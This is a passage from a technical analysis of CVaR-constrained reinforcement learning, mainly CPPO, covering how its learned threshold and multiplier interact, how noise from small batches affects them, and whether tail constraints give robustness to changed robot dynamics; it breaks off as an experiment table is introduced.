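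The limit d on that cost must then stay fixed, or at least end at a fixed value as in Kim and colleagues' method. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, one method's policies for a navigation task had a mean cost of 48 over all episodes and 116 over the worst 10%. CPPO's rule, applied to these costs, would set the next limit between 48 and 116, depending on K. A policy with a tail cost of 100 could then count as compliant, although the real limit was 25.

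Training also needs either an initial policy that meets the limit or a temporary limit that the initial policy can meet. Chow and colleagues' theory requires only that some policy keeps the CVaR strictly below the limit, not that training begins with one. Even this weaker condition can be hard to meet with a useful policy. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* tried four ways of tightening the constraint on the same navigation task. Returns fell towards zero while the tail cost stayed above about 130. Reducing the number of hazards to one still left a tail cost of 40.9 in a single training run. A fixed limit makes these failures easy to see, whereas a moving limit would have risen with the costs.

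A fixed multiplier on the tail penalty can also keep a policy within a limit, provided that someone tests the result against that limit. OQ-SAC used a fixed multiplier for each task, between 20 and 30 for simulated walkers and runners, and met the limit of 25 in every training run on three of four such tasks. In one comparison run on Ant, an adaptive multiplier gave a final return of −628, compared with an average of 2,656 for the fixed one.

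This test requires a reported tail cost from complete new episodes after training. The CVaR estimate used to update the multiplier can't replace it, because that estimate may come from discounted costs or from episodes generated by earlier policies. Mean costs aren't enough either. On one navigation task, OQ-SAC's mean cost of 20 was within the limit, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 204. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* updates its multiplier from the tail cost, but its main benchmark results give only mean costs, as *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* points out.

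## How fast and how accurately the threshold can follow the quantile

Every policy update changes the distribution of episode costs, so the learned threshold has to follow a moving quantile. CPPO updates the threshold once per batch. Ying and colleagues report no learning rates, batch size or confidence level and never plot the threshold, so we can't tell from their results whether it kept up. But the update rule alone determines how fast the threshold can move.

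### Speed limits

For costs, the threshold step in CPPO and in Chow and Ghavamzadeh's algorithm is

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta - \mathrm{lr}\cdot\lambda\left(1-\frac{\hat p}{1-\alpha}\right),$$

where p̂ is the share of the batch with a cost above η, and lr is the threshold's learning rate. If no episode exceeds the threshold, p̂ is 0 and η falls by lr·λ. If every episode exceeds it, p̂ is 1 and η rises by lr·λ·α/(1 − α). No batch can move it further. At α = 0.9 it can rise nine times as fast as it can fall, and at α = 0.99, 99 times as fast. The distance to the costs makes no difference: a threshold 1,000 above every cost falls no faster than one that is 1 above.

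Suppose all costs fall by v per iteration. The threshold keeps pace once its own average step is −v, which happens when

$$P(C>\eta) = (1-\alpha)\left(1-\frac{v}{\mathrm{lr}\cdot\lambda}\right).$$

If v is half of lr·λ and α = 0.9, only 5% of episodes exceed the threshold, so the threshold is at the 95% quantile instead of the 90% quantile. For normal costs with a standard deviation of 20, that makes it 7.3 too high. The CVaR estimate is only about 2 too high, because small threshold errors have a second-order effect on it. If v is larger than lr·λ, the threshold can't keep up, and the gap grows with every iteration.

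For returns, the directions are reversed, so the threshold ν can rise by at most lr·λ per iteration and can fall nine times as fast. Since training normally lowers costs and raises returns, both versions limit the threshold most in the direction it has to move as the policy improves. If the threshold had to rise by 3,000 undiscounted points in 1,000 iterations, as it might for CPPO on HalfCheetah, lr·λ would have to average at least 3. At lr = 0.01, the multiplier λ would then have to average at least 300.

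Ying and colleagues say they optimise all their algorithms with Adam, although their pseudocode shows plain gradient steps. If Adam also updated the threshold, its rescaling of the gradient would change these limits. A threshold far above or far below all costs would move by roughly lr per iteration, regardless of λ. The threshold would then also lose its advantage in the upward direction.

### A threshold that doesn't move

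The plain update does not move the threshold when λ = 0. Many methods that limit an average cost start λ at 0, since they have no threshold to move. *ECO* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to walk within energy limits, starts the multipliers of its PPO-based method at 0 and uses a step size of 0.001. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) uses an initial multiplier of 0.001 for a PPO baseline on a four-legged robot. With an initial multiplier of 0.001 and lr = 0.01, the threshold in CPPO could initially fall by only 0.00001 per iteration.

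Apart from sampling error, a violation is still detected when the threshold is frozen, because F(η) is never below the CVaR. If the policy breaks the limit, the multiplier rises and the threshold starts to move again.

But a frozen threshold can make the multiplier rise even when the policy satisfies the constraint. Suppose η is stuck at 0, the limit is 25 and the policy has a cost of exactly 10 in every episode. The CVaR is 10, well within the limit, but at α = 0.9 the estimate is F(0) = 10/0.1 = 100. The multiplier therefore rises as if the CVaR exceeded the limit by 75.

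### A threshold left too high

Suppose a policy's episode costs and its threshold were both around 100. The agent then learns a safer way of moving, and no episode has a cost above 25. Let the limit also be 25, with α = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01 for both the threshold and the multiplier. This rate is realistic for the multiplier, since Tangri and Calliess tried multiplier step sizes from 0.001 to 0.3 when they tuned CPPO for their comparison and chose values between 0.01 and 0.03.

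The policy now meets the limit, because its CVaR can't exceed 25. But the threshold is so high that every hinge penalty is zero, and the estimate overstates the risk at F̂(100) = 100 + 0 = 100, which is 75 above the limit. The constraint also has no effect on the policy. If costs rose back to 90, the estimate would still be 100 and no episode would have a penalty.

With λ held at 0.5, the threshold falls by 0.005 per iteration and takes 75/0.005 = 15,000 iterations to reach 25. CPPO, however, raises λ in response to the apparent violation, and a larger λ speeds up the threshold. Let x = η − 25 be the remaining gap. As long as no episode exceeds the threshold, each iteration changes the two values by

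$$\Delta x = -0.01\,\lambda,\qquad \Delta\lambda = 0.01\,x.$$

These are the equations of an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, with x as the position and λ in the role of the speed. After k iterations, the gap is approximately

$$x_k \approx 75\cos(0.01k) - 0.5\sin(0.01k),$$

which reaches zero at k ≈ 156. The threshold arrives almost a hundred times sooner than with a constant multiplier, but λ has grown from 0.5 to about 75.

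This does not affect the policy until η falls below the policy's highest costs. Each unit of cost above η then has a weight of λ/(1 − α), or 750. The penalty is now 150 times as heavy as at the start, even though the policy has met the limit throughout.

The multiplier takes much longer to fall than it took to rise. If costs are never negative, F̂ is never negative, so λ can fall by at most 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 per iteration, and falling by 75 takes at least 300 iterations. If the CVaR stays at 20, it takes 1,500 iterations. During that time the agent gives up reward to avoid a tail that was already acceptable.

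If the threshold has learning rate a, the multiplier λ has learning rate b, and λ starts small, the threshold takes about π/(2√(ab)) iterations to close the initial gap, and λ peaks at about √(b/a) times that gap. Making a 100 times larger cuts both the number of iterations and the peak in λ by a factor of ten. This is a reason for Chow and Ghavamzadeh's rule that the threshold should move fastest.

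CPPO's moving floor can cause the same oscillation even when the returns carry no risk. Suppose every episode in a batch has the same return, which rises by 3 per iteration, and the floor β rises with it. If the return threshold starts at the floor, the multiplier λ starts at 0, and both learning rates are 0.01, the threshold falls up to 300 behind. It catches up after about 314 iterations, when λ is about 600. The tail average equals the mean throughout, so λ grows only because the policy improves faster than the threshold can follow.

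### A threshold left too low

Now suppose the costs rise. The threshold is at 25 when the agent discovers a faster but rougher gait, whose costs are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Almost every episode exceeds the threshold, so the hinge penalty is simply C − 25 nearly everywhere. At α = 0.9, the estimate is

$$F(25) \approx 25 + \frac{100-25}{0.1} = 775,$$

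while the true CVaR is about 135. The policy does break the limit of 25, so λ should rise, but by 1.1 in the first iteration instead of 7.5.

This threshold also changes what the penalty discourages. When every episode's cost lies above η, subtracting η has no effect on the expected policy gradient, so the penalty acts as λ/(1 − α) times the mean cost and gives the worst episodes no extra weight. With η = 0, for example, the policy that always costs 10 and the one that costs 0 or 200 both get a CVaR estimate of 100, although their true CVaRs are 10 and 100.

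The threshold recovers faster in this direction. With the same learning rates and initial λ of 0.5, it would pass 60 after about 11 iterations if the policy kept the rough gait. By then λ would be about 70, almost as high as it is after 156 iterations in the opposite case.

In practice the policy wouldn't stay the same, because a heavy penalty on nearly all cost would quickly push it towards lower costs. These could drop below the threshold while λ was still high. The threshold would then be too high and would start to fall slowly. Because the update is asymmetric, a threshold that is too high lasts longer than one that is too low, but disrupts training less.

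### Noise from small batches

Even if the policy stood still, a batch would show only roughly where its quantile lies. With N independent episodes, the share above the true quantile q has a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)/N). Near q, moving the threshold by one unit changes this share by the density f(q). Dividing one by the other gives the standard error of a quantile estimated from one batch:

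$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/N}}{f(q)}.$$

For normal costs with a standard deviation of 20 and α = 0.9, this formula gives the earlier figure of 3.4 for 100 episodes and about 17 for four episodes. The second number is only a rough guide because the formula is meant for large batches.

The default batch in OpenAI's teaching code holds four full-length episodes, and on average 0.4 of them fall in a 10% tail. Ying and colleagues don't report using this default for CPPO.

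With such a batch, the threshold moves at every update, even when it equals the true quantile. In 66% of batches no episode exceeds the threshold, and it falls by lr·λ. In about 29%, one episode exceeds it, so p̂ is 0.25 and the threshold rises by 1.5·lr·λ. In the remaining 5%, two or more episodes exceed it, and it rises by at least 4·lr·λ. These changes average to zero.

Because each step is small, the threshold averages over many batches. Near the quantile, its expected error shrinks by a fraction lr·λ·f(q)/(1 − α) per iteration. The reciprocal of this fraction,

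$$\tau = \frac{1-\alpha}{\mathrm{lr}\cdot\lambda\cdot f(q)},$$

is the number of iterations over which the threshold forgets most of an old error. If λ and the policy are constant, the random error that remains has a standard deviation of about SE/√(2τ). A slow threshold is therefore precise but out of date, and a fast one is current but noisy. For the same normal costs, the numbers are:

| lr·λ | τ (iterations) | Random error, N = 4 | Random error, N = 100 | Lag when costs fall by 0.05 per iteration |
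|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2,280 | 0.25 | 0.05 | keeps growing |
| 0.1 | 114 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 11 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With lr = 0.01, these rows correspond to multipliers λ of 0.5, 10 and 100. Because λ is part of the step size for CPPO's threshold, one training run can pass through all three rows without the user choosing any of them. The threshold moves most slowly when the constraint hardly matters and is noisiest when the penalty is heaviest.

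At a step of 0.005, the threshold moves too slowly to follow the quantile, and noise isn't the problem even with four episodes per batch. Larger batches help only if the step is large enough to use them. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit update the threshold and multiplier with plain, unclipped gradients and clip only the policy's loss. They use 2,048 robots and α = 0.75. If the segments were independent and the standard deviation were 20, the standard error would be only about 0.6 per batch, which is small enough to let the threshold move quickly.

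The policy gradient benefits less from averaging, because PPO discards each batch after using it. Even a perfect threshold wouldn't remove the noise in the gradient estimate. Tangri and Calliess derive a lower bound on the estimate's relative variance, which is its variance divided by the squared length of the true gradient. For a simple estimate of the CVaR gradient from N episodes, without a critic, the bound is α/((1 − α)N). At α = 0.9 this is 0.09 with 100 episodes and 2.25 with four, so with four episodes the typical error is at least 1.5 times as large as the true gradient.

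### What the long-run average guarantees

One property of the update holds however the policy changes. Adding up K threshold steps makes all the intermediate values of η cancel, which leaves

$$\eta_K-\eta_0 = -\mathrm{lr}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\lambda_k\left(1-\frac{\hat p_k}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

Solving for the average of p̂, weighted by λ, gives

$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\,\hat p_k}{\sum_k\lambda_k} = (1-\alpha)\left(1+\frac{\eta_K-\eta_0}{\mathrm{lr}\sum_k\lambda_k}\right).$$

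If η stays bounded while the sum of the multipliers grows without limit, the last fraction goes to zero and the weighted average share of episodes above the threshold approaches 1 − α. This holds for any cost distribution, batch size or rate of policy change.

The threshold stays bounded if the costs are bounded and λ has a cap. It can only fall when it is above the highest possible cost, and only rise when it is below the lowest. Chow and Ghavamzadeh's projection also bounds it, but the identity is exact only as long as the projection doesn't shorten a step.

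The average can take a long time to approach its target. In the example with a threshold at 100 and costs of at most 25, no episode exceeds the threshold during the descent, so the average share is 0 instead of 10%. If λ stayed at 0.5 and the threshold remained at 25 after the descent, the average would come within a tenth of its target, at 9%, only after 150,000 iterations. If λ falls to zero permanently, the sum of the multipliers stops growing and the guarantee no longer holds.

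The threshold can be wrong in every iteration even if the average fraction of episodes above it is correct. Suppose all episodes cost 20 in nine iterations out of ten and 60 in the tenth, with a constant λ and a threshold near 40. The threshold falls by lr·λ nine times and then rises by 9·lr·λ, so it returns to where it started. Exactly 10% of all episodes exceed it, but the quantile of the current policy is always 20 or 60. The CVaR estimate is about 40 when the true value is 20, and about 240 when the true value is 60.

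An average exceedance of 10% in a training log is therefore weak evidence that the constraint measured the tail properly. To check the threshold, we would need to compare it with the quantile of many fresh episodes from the same policy. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* compares its auxiliary variable with measured data, though for costs at single time steps.

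### Making the threshold faster

An obvious repair is to drop λ from the threshold's step, as in Prashanth's algorithm. On its own, however, this can make matters worse. The table returns to the threshold that has to fall from 100 to 25, starting with λ = 0.5 and a multiplier learning rate of 0.01:

| Threshold step | Learning rate of η | Iterations to reach 25 | λ on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| With λ, held at 0.5 | 0.01 | 15,000 | 0.5 |
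| With λ | 0.01 | 156 | 75 |
| With λ | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| Without λ | 0.01 | 7,500 | 2,800 |
| Without λ | 1 | 75 | 29 |
| Without λ | 5 | 15 | 6.5 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, removing λ from the threshold update lets the multiplier climb to 2,800, because its growth no longer speeds up the threshold during the false violation. That speedup was crude, but removing λ helps only if the learning rate also suits the scale of the costs.

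A sensible learning rate is a fraction of the spread of recent costs. With a standard deviation of 20, a rate of 1 is a twentieth of the spread and a rate of 5 is a quarter. Scaling the rate this way also makes the algorithm independent of units. If we measured costs in cents instead of euros, the gap between the threshold and the quantile would be 100 times as large, and a fixed rate of 0.01 would need 100 times as many iterations to close it. A higher rate moves the threshold faster but makes it noisier. With four episodes per batch, a rate of 5 gives the threshold a random error of about 8.

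The threshold could also take several steps per batch. This seems natural, since OpenAI's code already reuses each batch for many policy steps. It works well with 100 episodes per batch, because the threshold moves towards the batch quantile, which differs from the true quantile by only about 3.4.

Fitting the threshold to a small batch can switch off the constraint. If the batch has fewer than 1/(1 − α) episodes, which means fewer than ten at α = 0.9, F̂ has its minimum at the highest cost in the batch. If the threshold settles there, no episode's cost exceeds it, so every hinge penalty is zero and λ has no effect. With batches this small, the threshold should come from the episodes of several recent batches, even if the policy gradient uses only the latest one.

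Something like this may have happened to the CPPO version that Tangri and Calliess tested on a small frozen-lake game, in which the agent should rarely exceed a cost limit. They set α = 0.98. At that level, the minimizing threshold is the highest cost in any batch of fewer than 50 episodes. All 12 settings they tried ended with 32% to 37% of episodes over the limit, against a target of 2%, and raising λ to its cap changed nothing. They conclude that the CVaR penalty gave the policy no usable gradient. Hinge penalties of zero would explain this, but they report no threshold values, so other causes remain possible.

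We can also change the multiplier's update so that a bad threshold does less damage. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* computes the violation from the empirical CVaR of a sliding window of recent episode costs. In the example, the false violation would disappear as soon as the old, high-cost episodes left the window, regardless of the threshold's value.

Tangri and Calliess instead gave CPPO's multiplier a proportional term, which adds a gain times the current violation to the slowly accumulated λ. In the example, a gain of 10 would raise λ to about 750 at once. The threshold would then reach 25 in about 45 iterations, and because the proportional term vanishes along with the gap, λ would end at about 8 instead of 75. With a gain of 200, however, the first step would overshoot, moving the threshold from 100 to −50, and every episode would count as part of the tail. In their experiments with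 a simulated four-legged robot, raising the gain to 600 reduced violations, but gains of 1,200 and more destabilised the multiplier and destroyed the reward.

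## The argument that a tail constraint protects against changed dynamics

A policy trained in a simulator often has to work under different dynamics, such as a heavier robot or a more slippery floor. Ying and colleagues argue that a CVaR constraint on the return helps with this. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* credits them with the stronger result that satisfying the constraint gives "safety guarantees in perturbed environments".

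### The argument in four steps

The argument depends on the value function range, which is the gap between the highest and the lowest state value V(s) of a policy. It has four steps:

1. If the transition probabilities change from P to P̂, the policy's mean return J changes by at most a multiple of the value function range (Theorem 1):

$$|J_{\hat P}-J_P| \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\Delta\,\bigl(\max_s V(s)-\min_s V(s)\bigr).$$

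2. The policy can't influence Δ, which measures how much the transitions change, but it can shrink the range by raising the value of its worst state.
3. Instead of the worst state's value, we can use the average value of the worst 1 − α of initial states.
4. This average is at least the average return of the worst 1 − α of episodes (Theorem 3). A floor on the tail of the returns is therefore also a floor on the tail of the initial values.

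Δ is the largest total variation distance between P and P̂ over all states and actions. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

### How much the bound allows

With γ = 0.99, Δ = 0.01 and a range of 1,000, the bound in Theorem 1 on the fall in mean return is 1,980. If every reward lies between 0 and 10, the discounted return is always between 0 and 1,000, so its mean can't fall by more than 1,000 and the bound adds no information.

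Ying and colleagues' own proof gives a bound half as large. It starts from an exact expression for the change in mean return:

$$J_{\hat P}-J_P = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s'}\bigl(\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\bigr)\,V(s')\right],$$

where the average is over the states and actions that the policy meets in the changed environment, with less weight on later steps. Moving 1% of the probability from the best next state to the worst lowers the expected value by 10. If this happens at every step, the discounted losses add up to 99 × 10 = 990. The factor of 2 in the theorem is unnecessary, but even 990 is almost the entire possible return.

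The bound is least useful for changes in robot mass, which Ying and colleagues test. Suppose the simulator is deterministic, so that a state and an action fix the next state. A slightly heavier robot then ends up in a slightly different state. The old and new distributions have no outcome in common, so Δ = 1 and the factor in front of the range is 198. The bound is therefore the same for one extra gram as for ten extra kilograms, so it doesn't explain why returns fall further as the mass changes more, a result that Ying and colleagues consider consistent with Theorem 1.

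The exact expression is more informative here. If the extra mass never lowers the value of the next state by more than 0.5, the mean return falls by at most 99 × 0.5 = 49.5. What matters is how steeply the value function changes between neighbouring states, not its range over all states. A CVaR constraint doesn't directly limit this steepness. (The version of the expression printed in Theorem 1 divides P by P̂ and drops the old next state when the two distributions don't overlap. The sum above, which appears in the proof, is correct in that case too.)

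Ying and colleagues have a reasonable reply to the charge that the bound is loose. A loose bound can still identify a useful quantity to control, and they use this one to separate Δ, which the environment determines, from the range, which the policy can influence. The reply works only if the CVaR constraint reduces the range.

### Noisy observations

Theorem 2 is a similar result for errors in what the agent observes. The agent sees a state ν(s) instead of the true state s and chooses its action accordingly. The mean return then changes by at most

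$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\Delta_\pi\,\bigl(\max_s V(s)-\min_s V(s)\bigr)+\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\Delta_\pi\,\max_{s,a}|R(s,a)|,$$

where Δ_π is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities in the true state and in the observed one. Suppose the policy draws a single number from a normal distribution, and the noise shifts the mean of this distribution by a tenth of a standard deviation. Then Δ_π is about 0.04. With a range of 1,000 and rewards of at most 10, the bound is about 4,000, again more than the whole possible return.

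Ying and colleagues see the two theorems as connecting two kinds of disturbance that others had treated separately, because the value function range appears in both. But in Theorem 2 the policy also affects the distance Δ_π, which is small if the policy's actions change only gradually with the observed state, whatever its value function range. The CVaR constraint doesn't address this second way to make a policy robust.

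### From the worst state to the worst start

Raising the lowest state value shrinks the range only if the highest value rises by less. Suppose a policy's state values lie between 100 and 900, and further training moves them to between 300 and 1,400. The lowest value has risen by 200, but the range has grown from 800 to 1,100, so the bound has grown too. Ying and colleagues point out that lowering the highest value would conflict with the aim of a high return. That is a good reason not to lower it, but the highest value can still rise.

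A small range isn't always desirable either, because a policy that fails from every state has a range near zero. Ying and colleagues attribute the robustness of two low-scoring baselines to this. They don't report measured ranges for any policy, so we can't check whether CPPO reduced the range.

The larger gap is in the third step. The range includes every state, while the relaxed version includes only initial states. Ying and colleagues justify the change by noting that CVaR approaches the worst case as α approaches 1. But that limit is the worst initial state, which may be much better than the worst state overall.

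Consider a robot that always starts on a path. It can walk fast for a reward of 10 per step or hold a rail for a reward of 8. A pit lies next to the path, where every reward is 0 and the robot can never escape. The robot never falls in during training. With γ = 0.99, walking fast returns exactly 1,000 in every episode and holding the rail returns 800.

Let the floor on the tail average be 700. Both policies meet it at every confidence level, because neither has any variation in its returns. Training therefore chooses the fast walk, whose value function range is 1,000, since the pit has a value of 0. Now suppose the floor becomes slippery, so that a robot walking fast falls into the pit with a probability of 1% per step. The value of the fast walk drops to

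$$\frac{10}{1-0.99\times 0.99}\approx 502.5,$$

while the robot that holds the rail still earns 800. The constraint held with room to spare, yet a change of Δ = 0.01 halved the return. The range does point in the right direction here, since it is only 800 for the robot with the rail, but the constraint doesn't act on it.

We could leave the pit out of the range, since the robot never reaches it in training. The fast walk's range would then be zero, but Theorem 1 would no longer apply to the slippery floor, where the robot does reach the pit.

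For states that the policy visits during training, the constraint does have some effect. Let M be the highest possible return and suppose a share p of episodes, no larger than 1 − α, passes through state s. If the tail average is at least β, those episodes must have an average return of at least

$$M-\frac{(1-\alpha)(M-\beta)}{p}.$$

With M = 1,000, β = 900 and α = 0.9, this is 800 for a state that 5% of episodes visit, and 0 for a state that 1% visit. The constraint therefore does little to prevent low returns from rare states, which a change in dynamics may make common. Discounting weakens it further for states late in an episode. A robot that earns 10 per step and falls at step 300 in every episode has a discounted return of 951, which meets the floor of 900.

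### From initial values to returns

The fourth step relies on Theorem 3, which holds for CVaR as the first section defined it. Like truncated returns, state values average out the bad luck within an episode, so the average of the worst initial values can't be lower than the average of the worst individual returns.

Ying and colleagues' proof needs an additional condition because it uses the shorthand definition of CVaR and assumes that the tail of initial values and the tail of returns contain the same share of episodes. The two shares can differ if a single return value has positive probability. Suppose every episode returns 0 or 1, and the probability of a 0 is spread evenly between 0 and 10% across initial states. At α = 0.9, the worst 10% of initial states have an average value of 0.905. The shorthand gives a tail average of 0.95 for the returns, which contradicts the theorem, while the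 correct tail average is 0.5.

Ying and colleagues replace initial values with returns because they can calculate each episode's return exactly but can't estimate the value of every state accurately. This is safe, since a floor on the returns guarantees the same floor on the initial values. However, the replacement can't restore the states that the third step left out.

The four steps give a reason to use the constraint but don't prove that it makes a policy robust. Zeng and Dixit's use of the argument is also circular. They state their CVaR constraint for the changed environment, but because they have no samples from it, they estimate both the return and the constraint with samples from the training environment. This substitution assumes that the two environments give similar results, which would mean the policy is already robust.

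### CVaR as a worst case over reweighted episodes

A different property of CVaR leads to an actual guarantee. For an episode cost C,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\max_w\left\{\mathbb{E}[w(\xi)\,C(\xi)] : 0\le w(\xi)\le \frac{1}{1-\alpha},\ \mathbb{E}[w(\xi)]=1\right\}.$$

Here w(ξ) is a weight that multiplies the probability of episode ξ. An imaginary adversary chooses the weights to make the average cost as high as possible, but no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). It does this by giving the maximum weight to the worst episodes until the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with ten episodes and α = 0.8, the maximum weight is 5. The episodes that cost 60 and 100 each go from a probability of 0.1 to 0.5, and the average cost is 80, which is the CVaR.

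A changed environment also makes some episodes more likely and others less likely. If no episode becomes more than 1/(1 − α) times as likely, the new probabilities are ones the adversary could have chosen, so the mean cost in the new environment is at most the CVaR in the old one. A policy that satisfies CVaR ≤ d in training therefore has a mean cost of at most d in every such environment. If the constraint is instead a floor β on the worst returns, the mean return in the new environment is at least β.

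Suppose 1% of episodes end in a fall with a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of 0. At α = 0.9, the CVaR is 10. If a new floor makes falls ten times as common, the mean cost is exactly 10. If falls become twenty times as common, the mean cost is 20, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The guarantee limits only the mean cost in the new environment. To limit the tail as well, we need a stricter constraint in training. For example, if no episode becomes more than twice as likely, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes in the new environment is at most that of the worst 5% in the old one.

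None of this depends on the training method: an ordinary PPO policy with the same true CVaR has the same guarantee.

### A budget for changed transitions

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, connect these weights to the dynamics of the environment. This is a separate paper from those whose gradients CPPO uses. An adversary multiplies the probability of each transition by a factor δ, and the product of the factors along any episode must stay within a budget:

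$$\delta_1(s_1\mid s_0)\,\delta_2(s_2\mid s_1)\cdots\delta_T(s_T\mid s_{T-1})\le\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

The highest expected cost the adversary can cause equals the CVaR (their Proposition 1). They contrast this with earlier robust methods, which allow the worst case at every step and so produce very cautious policies. Their adversary has one budget for all steps, so a large change at one step leaves less for the others.

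At α = 0.9, the budget is a factor of 10 per episode. Spread evenly over 1,000 steps, it lets each transition become only 0.23% more likely, since 10^(1/1000) ≈ 1.0023. This is very little for a change that affects every step. Suppose random noise pushes the robot at each step, and the new environment shifts the noise's mean by a tenth of its standard deviation. After 1,000 steps, a typical episode in the new environment is about 150 times as likely as it was in training, which is well over the budget of 10.

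The budget allows much larger changes in the probability of rare events. If a fall ends the episode, an episode can contain at most one, so the probability of a fall can be up to ten times as high at every step. The steps without a fall become less likely, so they use none of the budget. If an episode can contain two slips, each can become only about 3.2 times as likely, since 3.2² ≈ 10.

Proposition 1 is not quite correct as stated. Each factor in its formula depends only on the current and next states, but the proof assumes that the adversary can reweight whole episodes in any way, and some reweightings require it to remember earlier steps. Suppose an episode consists of two fair coin flips, each head costs 1, and the state between the flips does not record the first result. The worst three quarters of episodes cost 4/3 on average. An adversary with a budget of 4/3 can raise the mean cost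 to 4/3 if it can make the second flip depend on the first, but only to 7/6 if it has no memory. The CVaR is therefore still an upper bound on the mean cost the adversary can cause, and the guarantee requires only an upper bound.

### Outcomes that never occurred in training

The reweighting multiplies probabilities, so it affects only events that already have a nonzero probability, as Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. In the example with the path, the robot never falls into the pit during training, so no confidence level below 1 protects it on the slippery floor. A heavier robot in a deterministic simulator has the same problem, because it moves in ways that produce episodes that were impossible with the old mass.

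Varying the dynamics during training can help. If the simulator draws a new mass for each episode, the mass becomes part of the episode's random outcome. Testing on only the heaviest tenth of these masses makes each of those episodes ten times as likely as in training, which is within the budget at α = 0.9. Testing on masses outside the training range exceeds the budget. Zeng and Dixit, for example, vary the gain of the robot's joints between 22 and 27 in training and between 10 and 50 in one of their tests. If the simulator draws the test gains uniformly, 87.5% of them fall outside the training range.

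The guarantee is a sufficient condition, so a policy may well cope with changes it doesn't cover. Chow, Tamar and colleagues tested this on a grid with 80 obstacles, where each move had a 5% chance of going in a random direction. They trained one policy to minimise the mean cost and a risk-averse policy to minimise the average of the worst 11% of costs. Then they moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5 and ran each policy 400 times, on 20 altered maps. The mean-cost policy failed in more than 120 runs and the risk-averse policy in 5. On successful runs, the risk-averse policy's average cost was only about 4% higher, 18.878 against 18.137.

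An obstacle in a cell that used to be free makes a collision possible where it had been impossible, so the reweighting guarantee doesn't explain this result. More likely, the risk-averse policy kept further from obstacles because of the random moves, and this margin also helped when the obstacles moved. Such a margin protects against changes that resemble the randomness in training, but the theory doesn't give its size.

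### What later work corrected

Chow, Tamar and colleagues also proposed an algorithm for finding the policy with the lowest CVaR. It tracks the adversary's remaining budget and chooses the best action for each combination of state and remaining budget. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that this algorithm can fail to find the best policy, however finely it divides the budget. This result contradicts Theorems 5 and 7 of the 2015 paper, which concern the optimality of the policy and the accuracy of the algorithm.

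Their counterexample has a single decision. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it can take a reward of 0 or gamble on −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, it always receives 10. At α = 0.5, the worst half of outcomes averages 0 if the agent never gambles and −14 if it always does. The algorithm computes a value of 4, which no policy can reach, because it lets the agent choose its action after the adversary has divided the adversary's budget between the two states. A real policy has to be fixed before that division.

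Hau and colleagues confirm that the underlying decomposition correctly evaluates a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the adversary's choices. Godbout and Durand explain that when a policy acts on the remaining budget, the adversary's choices at single steps may not fit together into one consistent reweighting of episodes, so the computed value can exceed the policy's true tail average. They also prove that in some problems no single policy of this kind is optimal for every initial confidence level, and recommend training a separate policy for each level.

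This correction doesn't affect the guarantee from reweighting, which applies to any fixed policy, and Hau and colleagues don't dispute Proposition 1. They also state that methods that track the accumulated reward, including Chow and Ghavamzadeh's running budget, are unaffected. CPPO uses neither kind of dynamic programming.

### Which changes the theory covers

At α = 0.9, the reweighting guarantee applies to some changes and not to others:

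| Change in the environment | Does the guarantee apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Falls that end the episode become 8 times as likely at each step | Yes | No episode becomes more than 8 times as likely |
| The same falls become 20 times as likely | Only from α = 0.95 | The budget is 10 at α = 0.9 and 20 at α = 0.95 |
| The noise at each of 1,000 steps shifts by 0.1 standard deviations | No | Typical episodes become about 150 times as likely |
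| The robot is heavier and the simulator deterministic | No | The new episodes were impossible in training |
| An obstacle appears in a cell that was always free | No | The collision was impossible in training |

The condition can be weaker than the table suggests, because it depends only on the episodes' costs. If every range of costs becomes at most ten times as likely, the new mean cost is at most the original CVaR, even if the robot's movements are entirely new. But checking this requires episodes from the new environment, which we could use to measure the mean cost directly.

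Theorem 1 does apply to all five changes, including those that produce new outcomes. But its bound depends on a range that the constraint doesn't control, and for the heavier robot the bound permits any loss of return.

Both results concern only the quantity that the constraint limits, which in CPPO and in Zeng and Dixit's method is the return. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1,000 and bumps into people 50 times in every episode, with no penalty for collisions in its reward. Its tail return is also 1,000, and the reweighting guarantee covers a mean return of 1,000 in every environment within the budget, but it does not limit the collisions. To limit them under changed dynamics, the training constraint has to apply to the CVaR of the number of collisions.

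## Experiments with changed masses, terrain and markets

Any evidence that a tail constraint protects against a heavier robot or new terrain has to come from experiments, because the theory doesn't show it. Ying and colleagues ran the first such experiments for CPPO. They trained policies for robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, then changed the robots' mass or added errors to their observations.

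### Heavier and lighter robots

Ying and colleagues started from the policies of their training comparison, ten per method on each of five robots. Besides CPPO and PPO, it included plain policy gradient (VPG), PPO's predecessor TRPO, and PG-CMDP, the neural network version of Chow and Ghavamzadeh's algorithm. Before any change, CPPO and PPO had these returns (mean ± standard deviation):

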